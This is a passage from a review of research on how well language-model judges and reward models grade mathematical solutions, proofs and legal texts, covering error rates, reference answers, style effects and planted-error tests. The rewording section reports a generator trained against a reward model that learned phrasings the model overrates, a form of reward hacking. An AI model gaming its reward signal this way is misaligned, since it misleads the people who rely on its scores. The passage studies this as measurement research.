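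One wrong answer by Llama-3.1-8B concerns the chance that two random primes have an even sum. The model correctly wrote that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but counted this case among the even sums and concluded that the sum is always even. Qwen2.5-72B rejected the answer. A stronger generator is more likely to overlook a case early and then reason consistently from there, which leaves no contradiction for a judge to notice.

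Faulty labels could produce a similar trend, however. Suppose the program that compares answers with the key marks 10% of correct answers wrong, perhaps because of their format. If a generator gets 600 of 1,000 answers right, the program labels 460 answers wrong, 60 of which are correct. A perfect judge would accept those 60, so its measured false positive rate would be 13%. If a stronger generator gets 950 right, 95 of the 145 answers labeled wrong are correct, and the same judge's measured rate would be 66%.

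The researchers guarded against this by rechecking mismatches with other programs and two language models. That doesn't help if the answer key is wrong, and a strong generator is the most likely to answer such a question correctly. Still, the decline in obvious mistakes suggests that much of the trend is real.

### What a judge gains from being able to solve the question

In *Variation in Verification*, models that solved more questions were generally better judges, but how much better depended on how hard the questions were. The paper measures judging by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Random verdicts score 0.5.

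On mathematics problems with an average success rate of 20–30%, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet as judges both had a balanced accuracy of about 0.7. On problems of medium difficulty, judging performance rose almost linearly with solving performance. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything, but their balanced accuracies differed by about 0.1, so knowing the answer was evidently not enough to notice the mistakes in another model's solution.

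On hard questions about ordinary-language reasoning, the judges did worse than chance. The researchers attribute this to the judges comparing the answers with their own wrong ones. If a judge picks one of the two wrong options at random on a three-option question and accepts only answers that match it, it never accepts the correct answer and accepts half of the wrong ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.25, the same value the latent-solver formula gives for a competence of 0.

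A stronger judge does not necessarily make fewer errors of every kind. When judging answers from the strongest generator in this subject area, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B each rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more of them than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o had a slightly higher balanced accuracy only because it accepted more of the correct answers.

Two versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before giving a verdict also rejected more correct answers on hard questions and missed more of the errors made by strong generators. Unlike the other judges, they caught more wrong answers when questions were easier. Telling Qwen2.5-72B to solve the question before judging left the two main trends in place.

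### Judges with and without a correct reference

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) separated the questions each judge could answer from those it couldn't. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions about business and finance, with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions. Three annotators graded each of the 1,200 answers against a worked solution, and marked an answer wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers chose questions with clear answers and left out the 14% of responses that had no clear verdict.

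Five of the models then acted as judges. In one test, the judge saw a correct and a wrong answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its choice changed. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with the annotators. A kappa of 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is full agreement.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own reference | Could not answer: human reference |
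|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Without a reference, every judge did worse on the questions it couldn't answer, and Phi-4 fell to chance level. On the same questions, a human-written reference raised GPT-4o's kappa from 0.30 to 0.83, so the main obstacle was not knowing the right answer, though those questions were presumably harder in other ways too.

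Letting GPT-4o write its own reference raised its kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it could answer, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on questions it could not. This is consistent with the judge committing to its own answer when it writes a reference, whether that answer is right or wrong.

The results were weaker when judges graded one answer at a time. Without a reference, GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.46 on questions it could answer and 0.16 on the others. A human reference raised these to 0.59 and 0.81. With the reference, kappa was unexpectedly lower on the questions GPT-4o could answer, possibly because kappa tends to be lower when most answers have the same label, as they probably do on easy questions. The pairs in the table don't have this problem, because each contains one correct and one wrong answer.

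So GPT-4o made many errors even on questions it could answer. Sun and colleagues found the same gap in their study of solving and judging, described earlier. This means a small judge with a correct reference can do better than a large one without it, as Krumdick and colleagues found when they compared Qwen2.5 7B with GPT-4o.

The reference has to be correct, but a person doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' overall kappa was 0.69 when they were given references written by people and 0.61 when they were given references written by GPT-4o and checked by people. It was 0.46 with no reference, 0.50 with a reference for an unrelated question, and 0.21 with a subtly wrong reference.

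Wrong references mainly caused false negatives, because correct answers no longer matched them. Sometimes a judge noticed the error in the reference and graded the answer correctly anyway, but a judge that overrules references could also overrule a correct one.

Such mistakes in references are common enough to matter. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers that came with the MT-Bench questions, and the researchers found that 15 of the 40 were wrong or reached a correct answer through invalid reasoning. They rewrote these before the experiment.

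Judges also accepted more wrong answers when grading their own. This held on average for every kind of reference, but the gap was largest when the judge had no reference or had written one itself. An obvious explanation is that a judge repeats the errors it made when answering. A correct human reference reduced both the gap and the overall error rates.

### Small judges that see the answer

*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested judges under easier conditions. Each of 16 small models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, received the question, the correct answer and another model's solution, and had to decide whether the solution's answer was correct. The solutions came from two generators on eight benchmarks, for a total of 64,824 judgments in each setting.

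The most accurate judge, Phi-4, agreed with the answer key 89.55% of the time. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.22%. The top judges scored 92–97% on mathematics but only 76–80% on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. The judges made a fair number of mistakes even though they could see the correct answer and should mostly have needed only to compare it with the one they were grading.

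By contrast, a judge without a reference answer may do little better than guess. Laddha and colleagues note that GPT-4o was close to chance on the hard pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark by Tan and colleagues in which judges choose between a correct and a wrong answer.

When most answers are correct, an accuracy of 90% is weak evidence that a judge can detect wrong ones. The two generators in the SLMJury study solved 95.45% and 82.49% of the GSM8K problems, so a judge that approved every GSM8K answer would have an accuracy of 89%. If 90% of the answers are correct, a judge with 95% accuracy could still accept half of the wrong ones.

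Reasoning before giving a verdict did not always help the judges. The researchers compared verdicts of at most 10 tokens (roughly, words or parts of words) with verdicts that followed up to 8,192 tokens of reasoning. Eight of the 13 judges that could work both ways did better on mathematics with the short verdict. Phi-4's overall accuracy fell from 89.55% to 87.17% when it reasoned first.

On general tasks, eight of the 13 judges did better with reasoning. Qwen3-4B improved from 71% to 95% on WinoGrande, where a model has to work out which of two things a sentence refers to. One possible reason for the split, which the experiment doesn't test directly, is that checking a number against the answer key takes little reasoning, and a longer assessment gives the judge more chances to reject an obvious match.

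Combining judges did little to remove the errors. A majority vote of three good judges was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. When three judges debated and revised their verdicts, accuracy fell in every version tested. The judges may have tended to make the same mistakes, which would help explain both results.

### Why some judges accept too much and others reject too much

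The direction of a judge's errors varies widely. Gupta and Joshi report the following rates from earlier studies. The first two rows come from the MATH-500 benchmark, and the third comes from tests with artificially corrupted solutions.

| Method | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% |
| Language-model judge | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% |

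Gupta and Joshi conclude in their survey that the direction of a judge's errors depends on what the judge checks and who built it, not just on whether it is a program or a language model. The experiments above suggest how.

A judge that looks for a match with an expected answer rejects anything it can't match. The rule-based program, the strictest judge of this kind, accepted no wrong answers on MATH-500 but rejected correct ones, as such programs often do when an answer has an unexpected format. A language model that compares each answer with its own also rejects correct answers, mainly on hard questions, where its own answer is often wrong.

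A judge that looks for mistakes accepts an answer by default and rejects it only if it finds one. Such a judge will accept many wrong answers from a strong generator, whose mistakes are harder to see. The same language model can accept by default on some questions and reject by default on others. This would explain why the judges in *Variation in Verification* rejected nearly half of the correct answers to the hardest questions but accepted most of a strong generator's wrong answers.

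Whether a reward model makes more false positives or false negatives also depends on the threshold its user sets. AceMath's 2.0% and 39.2% therefore apply to a particular threshold, and another could give a different balance.

The measured false positive rate also depends on the wrong answers in the test. Deliberately corrupted solutions may contain mistakes that are easier to spot than those a generator makes naturally, so AceMath's false positive rate could be higher in normal use. The difference between 2.0% and 33.6% is therefore partly due to the tests themselves.

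Whether a judge tends to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones can matter more than its total amount of error. The language-model judge and AceMath are fairly close when measured by true positive rate minus false positive rate, at 0.50 and 0.59. But if only one answer in 20 were correct and the error rates stayed the same, 62% of the answers AceMath accepted would be correct, compared with 12% for the language-model judge.

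Asking a judge to be stricter may have little effect. In the SLMJury study, Laddha and colleagues gave the best judges six roles, including a strict and a lenient one, and the judges' accuracy varied by no more than 0.55%. But those judges could see the correct answer, which left less room for strictness to change their verdicts. Accuracy could also stay stable if a stricter role reduced false positives but added a similar number of false negatives.

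### Right answers from bad reasoning

When a judge rejects a right answer because the argument behind it is invalid, a test against an answer key counts the rejection as a false negative. An example counted this way in *Variation in Verification* shows that it can be unclear whether the judge made an error. The question lists statements about mammals and teeth, including that platypuses are mammals, and asks whether one can infer that platypuses are reptiles. The answer in the key is "uncertain", because nothing in the statements rules out that a mammal is also a reptile. Llama-3.1-8B gave this answer, but its reasoning was that being a reptile would contradict being a mammal, which would make the answer "no".

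The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected the solution on the grounds that the answer should be "no". According to the answer key, this is clearly a mistake. If the solution's argument also has to be valid, the rejection is defensible, but the judge gave the wrong reason for it and had described the solution's reasoning as mostly correct.

On hard multiple-choice questions, many correct answers can be lucky guesses. Suppose a generator can solve 10% of a set of four-option questions and guesses on the rest. It will guess another 22.5% of the set correctly, so 69% of its correct answers will be guesses. If the written reasoning behind those guesses is unsound, a judge that accepts only sound reasoning will appear to have a false negative rate of 69%. Part of the high rejection rate on hard questions could therefore come from judges correctly rejecting bad reasoning.

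Lucky guesses are rarer when the answer is a number or a formula. Yeadon and colleagues found only two invalid arguments among their physics solutions with correct answers. But an answer key cannot identify those two, so someone has to read the whole solution to find them.

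## Judges tested against expert grading of whole arguments

Several research teams have compared judge models' grades for whole arguments with experts' grades. Expert grading is slow, so these studies are smaller than those based on answer keys, and the experts sometimes disagree. But these studies offer the most direct evidence of how judges handle proofs.

### Research problems and their authors' solutions

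*Judging What We Cannot Solve* (Son, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 70 research-level problems collected from university mathematicians, in fields such as representation theory, geometry and homotopy theory. Leading models solved between 7% and 47% of them. Each problem came with its author's solution and nine solutions by language models, four correct and five wrong. Reviewers compared each model's final answer with the author's, then checked whether the derivation was valid.

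The researchers tested eight judges on these solutions without giving them a reference. Two were reward models specialised in mathematics, and two were generative reward models, which write a short critique before scoring. The other four were language models prompted to work on the problem themselves, check the solution step by step and score it from 1 to 10.

The table gives three measures in percent: the within-question AUC, how often the top-scoring solution was correct, and how often the expert's solution scored above the average wrong one. Random scores would give about 50 on all three.

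| Judge | Type | AUC | Top solution correct | Expert above average wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-72B-RM | reward model | 20.75 | 8.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B | reward model | 34.05 | 36.9 | 1.6 |
| Llama3.3-Nemotron-49B-GenRM | generative reward model | 49.57 | 43.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-GenRM | generative reward model | 67.85 | 65.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | prompted judge | 65.81 | 61.3 | 47.1 |
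| GPT-OSS-20B | prompted judge | 69.03 | 72.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | prompted judge | 69.48 | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | prompted judge | 71.42 | 67.2 | 48.6 |

AceMath scored the wrong solution above the correct one in about four out of five comparisons. It never scored an expert's solution above the average wrong one. The prompted judges did much better but still misranked roughly three pairs in ten.

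Son and colleagues think style explains much of this. The experts' solutions are often terse and rely on intuition, while the models' solutions are longer and follow a standard format. For example, one expert recognises the requested number as a count of symmetric plane partitions, cites the known formula and gives the result. Another reduces the problem to computing one algebraic object and leaves that step to the reader as standard algebra.

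The prompted judges' scores fit this explanation. The correct solutions' average score was higher than the wrong ones' on 76–86% of problems, but the expert's own solution scored above the wrong ones' average on only 47–67%. This needn't be a bias, because under the prompt a high-level argument was insufficient unless explicitly justified. A judge that marked down a two-line solution was therefore partly following instructions.

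The terseness of the experts' solutions can't fully explain AceMath's overall AUC of 20.75. An expert wrote only one of the five correct solutions to each problem, and models wrote the other four. Even if the expert's solution lost every comparison, the AUC for the other four would be at most 26, so AceMath also tended to score wrong model-written solutions above correct ones. For Qwen2.5-Math-RM the same calculation gives a limit of 43, so the experts' solutions could account for much of its shortfall.

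The reward models were also at a disadvantage because they scored each solution once, whereas the other judges' scores were averages of 64 runs. Son and colleagues attribute the reward models' poor results to this smaller amount of computation, but it can't explain why they fell below chance. These reward models are deterministic, so they would give a solution the same score on every run. Random noise can't push an AUC below 50 either.

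A more plausible cause is that the researchers had to extend the reward models' context windows, which may have distorted the scores of long solutions. If wrong solutions tended to be longer or shorter than correct ones, this could push the AUC below 50. The solutions also came from five different models. If one of them wrote a large share of the wrong solutions, a reward model that gave its style higher scores would tend to score wrong solutions above correct ones. The next section covers experiments that change only a solution's style, which can separate some of these explanations.

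### Wrong solutions that score above average

We can get error rates from these scores by counting a solution as accepted if it scores above the judge's average for that problem. By this rule, Qwen3-235B accepted 90% of the correct model-written solutions and 53% of the wrong ones. More than half of the wrong solutions could score above average because this judge gave most solutions scores near 10, and a few low scores pulled the average down.

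Son and colleagues examined 112 wrong solutions that GPT-OSS-120B had scored above average. GPT-5 Pro labelled the errors and a doctoral student in mathematics confirmed the labels. A solution could have several:

- 80 solutions (71.4%) skipped steps that a reader would need to reconstruct the argument.
- 77 (68.8%) contained incorrect reasoning, such as an invalid step or a wrong calculation.
- 35 (31.3%) supported a key claim mainly by naming a known result, without deriving it or stating its conditions.

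Some also chose one reading of an ambiguous problem without saying so. One example of incorrect reasoning is the claim that every tree (a connected network without loops) on n numbered points can be made from a smaller tree by adding point n in one of two ways. Both ways give point n one or two links, but in a four-point star-shaped tree with point 4 at the centre, point 4 has three links.

At least 45 of the 112 solutions both skipped steps and contained incorrect reasoning. In 35 solutions, the graders marked no incorrect reasoning. These may be harder for judges, because a judge looking for false statements might find none and would have to notice that something was missing.

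It is unclear how far these percentages explain the judge's errors, because there is no matching count for correct solutions. The experts also skipped steps and cited known results. The sample also includes only solutions that scored below average on an alternative test designed by the same researchers. Wrong solutions that neither method detected may have different flaws.

### Scoring a solution by what it helps to solve

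The alternative test doesn't ask a model whether a solution is correct. It measures whether the solution helps a model answer related questions, on the assumption that a correct solution contains a method that works elsewhere. The procedure has four steps:

1. The problem's author writes one or two related questions with known answers. They use the same main idea as the original problem and should be straightforward for someone who has understood it.
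2. A language model receives the original problem, one candidate solution and one of the related questions.
3. The model tries to answer the related question many times, and a program checks each answer.
4. The candidate's score is the share of correct answers, averaged over the related questions.

For instance, if the model answers one related question correctly in 24 of 32 attempts and the other in 8 of 32, the candidate's score is (0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5.

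One problem in the collection is to find a number that depends on a group of symmetries called D₈. The correct solutions show that it equals the number of "left cells", which are the parts of a particular division of the group, and get 11,504. A wrong solution starts the same way but takes the number of left cells to be the number of irreducible representations, and gets 170. One related question is to find the corresponding number for another group, E₇, which a model that copies this mistake will also get wrong.

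The test separated correct from wrong solutions better than the same models did as judges, though the gain for Qwen3-235B was small:

| Model | AUC as judge | AUC in the new test | Top solution correct, as judge | Top solution correct, new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.4 | 79.6 | 67.2 | 76.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 69.0 | 79.2 | 72.1 | 74.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 65.8 | 76.2 | 61.3 | 75.8 |
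| Qwen3-235B | 69.5 | 71.4 | 62.6 | 73.4 |

Both methods used 64 runs per solution and similar amounts of text, so extra computation doesn't explain the gain. Scores for the experts' solutions changed the most. With GPT-OSS-120B, these solutions scored above the average wrong solution on 83% of problems, up from 49%. A short solution can evidently convey the method even if it looks incomplete to a judge.

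For Qwen3-235B, the new test mostly traded false positives for false negatives. Under the above-average rule, only 8–14% of wrong solutions passed, compared with 53% when the model acted as a judge, but the share of correct model-written solutions that failed rose from 10% to 48%. The true positive rate minus the false positive rate therefore rose only from 0.37 to about 0.4. The two scores did contain different information, so a simple classifier that used both was right about 80% of the time, compared with 67% for the judge's score alone and 73% for the new score alone.

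One objection is that usefulness isn't the same as correctness. A solution with the right method and a mistake in the last line may help as much as a correct one, and the model may fix the mistake. A correct solution may not help at all if it depends on a trick specific to the problem.

The related questions also have to be of the right difficulty, because the model answers very easy ones correctly and very hard ones incorrectly whatever solution it has seen. This probably explains why the ordinary judge did better than the new test on 77 easier, contest-level problems. With GPT-OSS-20B, the judge had an AUC of 69.1 on these problems, against 64.0 for the new test, and its top-scoring solution was correct 94% of the time, against 86%.

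Having experts write related questions with verified answers is expensive, so Son and colleagues also tried automatic methods on two sets of graduate-level problems made from theorems in published papers. The new test had AUCs of 62.0 and 69.8, while the ordinary judge was close to chance at 51.3 and 48.8. This is weaker evidence than the main experiment, because the answers came from agreement between models and a judge model labelled the solutions.

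### Olympiad proofs: from chance to near-expert accuracy

In early 2025, judge models could hardly tell correct Olympiad solutions from wrong ones. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues (2025) had seven evaluators with Olympiad medals or doctoral-level training grade solutions by five models to 455 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) shortlists. No model solved more than 4% of the problems completely. DeepSeek R1 gave the right final answer to 63% of the problems that had one, so an answer key would have accepted those solutions, but none of them was fully correct.

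The same five models then judged wrong solutions with obvious fallacies and correct solutions to the same problems:

| Judge | Wrong solutions accepted (false positives) | Correct solutions rejected (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 43% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 50% | 48% |
| o1 | 39% | 69% |
| o1-mini | 45% | 64% |
| o3-mini | 31% | 74% |

The last three accepted a larger share of wrong solutions than of correct ones. When a judge was given one of each and told that exactly one was correct, it picked the right one 46–57% of the time. As with the research problems, style may have affected the results. All the correct solutions came from a website for mathematics enthusiasts and all the wrong ones from language models, so a judge biased toward model-written text would have tended to choose the wrong solution.

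Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, avoided this problem by using only model-written proofs. Thirteen former IMO contestants and finalists in national selections graded 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems as correct or incorrect, and found 43% correct. The researchers tested judges on 292 of the proofs. GPT-5 agreed with the graders 89.3% of the time, or 90.8% when it took a majority vote of five verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.4%, o3 83.1% and GPT-4.1 61.4%. Since 36% of these proofs were correct, a judge that rejected every proof would have scored 64%, which is higher than GPT-4.1's result.

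These accuracies limit how large each kind of error can be. GPT-5 disagreed with the graders on about 31 proofs, so its false positive rate was at most 17%, if it accepted a wrong proof every time, and its false negative rate was at most 30%, if it rejected a correct proof every time. Both limits are well below the rates of the judges in *Brains vs. Bytes*. The newer judges were clearly better, but the difference in proofs may account for some of the gap.

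Judges have improved unevenly. On 560 proofs of undergraduate competition problems, GPT-5's accuracy was 83.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 70.9%. Three of the four models that judged both their own and others' proofs were least accurate on their own. For example, o3 judged 77% of its own proofs correctly. Krumdick and colleagues found a similar weakness in their study of references.

The experts' grades also revealed a difference that checking only final answers would have missed. On recent competition problems with numerical answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar final-answer accuracy, but when their proofs also had to be valid, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost only 8% of its score while o3 lost almost 30%.

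### How far experts agree

Two graders independently marked about a tenth of the Open Proof Corpus and agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each had accepted 43% of proofs at random, they would have agreed 51% of the time, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.80.

If graders make mistakes independently, 90.4% agreement means that each is wrong about 5% of the time. Dekoninck and colleagues found that most disagreements arose because one grader had overlooked an error, rather than because the instructions were unclear. Both graders may miss an error that is hard to see and agree on the wrong verdict, so the true error rate is probably higher than 5%.

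A 5% error rate among graders makes it hard to compare strong judges. A perfect judge would agree with the graders only 95% of the time, and a judge as good as a grader would agree about 90% of the time. GPT-5's 90.8% agreement therefore puts it at about the level of a single grader on this material. With only 292 proofs, the margin of error is about three percentage points. If judges and graders overlook the same errors, their agreement also overstates the accuracy of both.

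A judge can score fairly well on these proofs without checking any mathematics. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, tried a rule that accepts a proof if the text contains three hyphens in a row and the problem doesn't contain the word "triangle", and rejects all others. The rule was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. It works because models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which produced more correct proofs than the others, separate sections with hyphens. A small classifier trained on numerical summaries of the texts was right 75% of the time, more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

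The same researchers tested GPT-5 on harder material, 48 proofs that a weaker model, GPT-OSS-120B, wrote for two of the hardest problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them, a false positive rate of 15%. Taking a majority vote of five verdicts didn't fix this, and neither did giving GPT-5 a reference solution. The rate is no worse than the limit calculated for the Open Proof Corpus, but here every proof that GPT-5 accepted was wrong because the set contained no correct ones.

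Changing a judge's prompt can greatly change its balance of false positives and false negatives. With a general-purpose prompt, Qwen3-30B rejected 0.1% of the correct proofs in a set of 204, but only 18% of the proofs it accepted were correct. With a prompt from a system built for IMO problems, it rejected 13% of the correct proofs, and 58% of those it accepted were correct. These figures imply that it accepted about one-seventh as many wrong proofs with the second prompt.

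Son and colleagues tried three prompts on the research problems, and each judge ranked the solutions in nearly the same order every time, with rank correlations above 0.9. This may still be consistent with the previous finding, because a stricter prompt can lower all scores without changing their order. Such a prompt would greatly change the error rates for someone who accepts or rejects single proofs, but would make little difference to someone who picks the highest-scoring proof.

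Training on experts' verdicts can have a similar effect. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on verdicts from the Open Proof Corpus. The trained model accepted about three-quarters fewer wrong proofs in the set of 204 and still accepted 95% of the correct ones. On hard problems with known final answers, however, its acceptance rate fell from 67% to 17% for solutions with right answers and from 44% to about 10% for those with wrong answers.

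The researchers suspect the judge had learned to detect missing justifications more than mathematical errors. Some of the new rejections may have been correct, since a bad argument can reach a right answer, but the judge had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

### Partial credit for planted errors

Olympiad graders usually give marks from 0 to 7, so they must decide how serious an error is as well as whether there is one. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026), Ospanov, Feng and colleagues tested whether LLMs can do this. They took reference solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems from MathArena, a project that tests models on recent competitions, and planted errors that should lose a specific number of marks under MathArena's marking schemes. Two experts graded each of the resulting 48 faulty or partly faulty proofs.

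The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a difference of four marks counts sixteen times as much as a difference of one. The two experts had a kappa of 0.76. They gave the same mark to 58% of the proofs and were within one mark of each other on 85%.

No judge reached 0.70, a common minimum for automatic scoring in education, even with the reference solution and the marking scheme. Without them, the best judge reached 0.53. The table shows four judges that had both documents and took a majority vote of 16 grades. The typical error is the root mean square error, and a positive bias means the judge was too generous.

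| Grader | Kappa | Typical error (marks) | Average bias (marks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, compared with each other | 0.76 | 1.09 | 0.08 in size |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | 2.13 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 2.50 | +1.38 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | 3.04 | +1.81 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.28 | 3.05 | +2.15 |

Marks don't translate directly into false positives and false negatives, because there is no pass mark. But three of the four judges scored arguments more than one mark too high on average, which is the graded equivalent of accepting wrong arguments. The fourth, DeepSeek, was slightly too harsh.

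These results are surprisingly weak, because the judges had an easier task than usual. They could compare each proof with the reference solution it came from and look for the differences. Style is also unlikely to explain the results, since every proof started as a good solution. The judges may have found the errors but misjudged how many marks to deduct. Some of the planted errors affected a fundamental step and led to a series of lost marks.

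Ospanov and colleagues reduced the over-marking by changing how the judge chose a mark. A model first wrote a defence of each mark from 0 to 7. It then rated how fair each defence was, giving more ratings to the marks that looked most promising or had been rated least. This raised Gemini's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its bias from 1.38 to 0.34 marks. Kimi's bias almost disappeared, but its kappa reached only 0.35, so its marks were about right on average and still often wrong for individual proofs.

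The study used different tasks and judges from those behind the near-expert results on the Open Proof Corpus, which may explain why the two seem to conflict. A judge that takes off two marks where an expert takes off five may still agree with the expert that the proof is incorrect. None of the four judges in the table is among the strongest models of late 2026.

### Three legal judgments

A small study from Poland shows a similar problem outside mathematics. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, had three models take the written exam for the National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes about public contracts. Each model wrote a legal judgment on the same case. The official exam committee graded the judgments out of 100, with 50 needed to pass. GPT-4o then graded them using criteria from the committee's documents and a correct legal analysis of the case.

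| Author of the text | Committee: total | GPT-4o: total | Committee: use of legal provisions (of 30) | GPT-4o: use of legal provisions (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The committee failed all three texts and GPT-4o passed them comfortably, so all three were false positives at the exam's pass threshold. GPT-4o also hardly distinguished between the texts. Its scores were within 5 points of each other, while the committee's spanned 29 points.

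The disagreement was mostly about substance. GPT-4o and the committee gave GPT-4.1's text almost the same marks for language, 8 and 7 out of 10. Of the 51 points between their totals, 50 came from the use of legal provisions and the analysis of the facts. The committee found that the texts cited irrelevant or non-existent provisions, and that GPT-4.1 had invented a legal issue.

Three texts about one case can't establish an error rate, and GPT-4o was already an old model at the time. The committee's experience suggests why a judge model might make this mistake. Its members also thought the texts looked legally sound at first, and they found the errors only on closer reading.

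## Experiments that change one feature of a solution or check the judge's reasons

In many of the comparisons so far, correct and wrong solutions also differed in length, style or author, so it was hard to tell which difference affected the score. Researchers can separate these effects by changing one feature of a solution and scoring both versions. If they reword a solution but keep its argument, any change in the score comes from the wording. They can also measure how much the judge penalises an error by inserting it into a solution and changing nothing else.

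Generative judges also write down their reasons, so researchers can check whether a judge found the error or reached the right verdict some other way.

### Rewording solutions

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of change on solutions from ProcessBench, a mathematical reasoning benchmark in which people marked the errors. GPT-4o wrote the altered versions, and two process reward models scored them. The table gives the average change in score, where a fall from the highest score to the lowest would be −1.

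| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make it terser | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Add a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording hardly affected either model's scores. A false assumption affected the two models' scores very differently, but this may be partly because the scores measure different things. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, while Skywork's estimates the chance of reaching the right final answer. In the paper's example, the added sentence assumes that two numbers are greater than 20, and the solution could still reach the right answer if later steps ignored it. Skywork's small penalty is harder to justify when the question's numbers have changed, because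 the solution then answers a different question.

Qwen's score usually fell by a full point or hardly at all, so the average change of −0.78 suggests that it missed roughly a fifth of the false assumptions. Some of the solutions whose scores hardly fell may already have contained an error, which would have left little room for a drop. For solutions paired with an unrelated question, the paper's text describes a larger drop for Skywork, but its summary table shows a larger one for Qwen.

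Wording affected scores more once a generator had trained on them. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model to maximise the score from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Skywork's model, then gave the trained model new competition problems to solve. Its solutions scored 0.641 on average, up from 0.246 before training. Rewording these solutions cut the average to 0.472, so 0.169 of the 0.395-point gain, or 43%, depended on the wording.

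Gupta and Joshi cite this result in their survey as evidence that process reward models "reward surface form over logical validity". The figure is accurate, but it comes from one reward model and one trained generator. Rewording ordinary solutions had almost no effect, though that test used the larger version of Skywork's model. A plausible explanation is that style does not generally affect the reward model's scores, and that the generator learned particular phrasings that the reward model overrates.

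The trained generator's accuracy on its training problems never exceeded 4%, so the 57% of the gain that remained after rewording isn't evidence of better reasoning either. The reward model was giving high scores to wrong solutions for their content as well as their wording.

Some judges accept responses that contain no argument. Gupta and Joshi report average false positive rates of 81% for Llama-3-70B, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for o1 when the response was only a single symbol or a stock opening for a chain of reasoning.

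### Planting errors

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, planted errors in answers to 2,092 questions about medicine, law, science, mathematics, logic and general knowledge. GPT-4o wrote a flawed version of each correct answer, with one of four kinds of error:

- a fabricated fact, such as an invented statistic;
- a reversed logical relationship, such as treating a necessary condition as sufficient;
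- an overclaim, which removes the hedges from a qualified statement;
- an omission, which deletes an essential condition, such as a case in which a treatment is unsafe.

Seven judges chose the better answer in each pair and gave a short explanation. Most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most kinds of error. When the correct answer came first, all seven chose it for 88% of the questions.

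To make the task harder, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 139 of the pairs. It added a minor flaw to the better answer and one or two true statements to the worse one, which kept its planted error. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the better answer. Random choices would give about 50%.

| Judge | All errors | Fabricated fact | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
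| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76 | 81 | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 72 | 38 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71 | 67 | 38 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70 | 77 | 33 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 68 | 56 | 57 |
| GPT-4o | 60 | 42 | 37 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51 | 27 | 52 |

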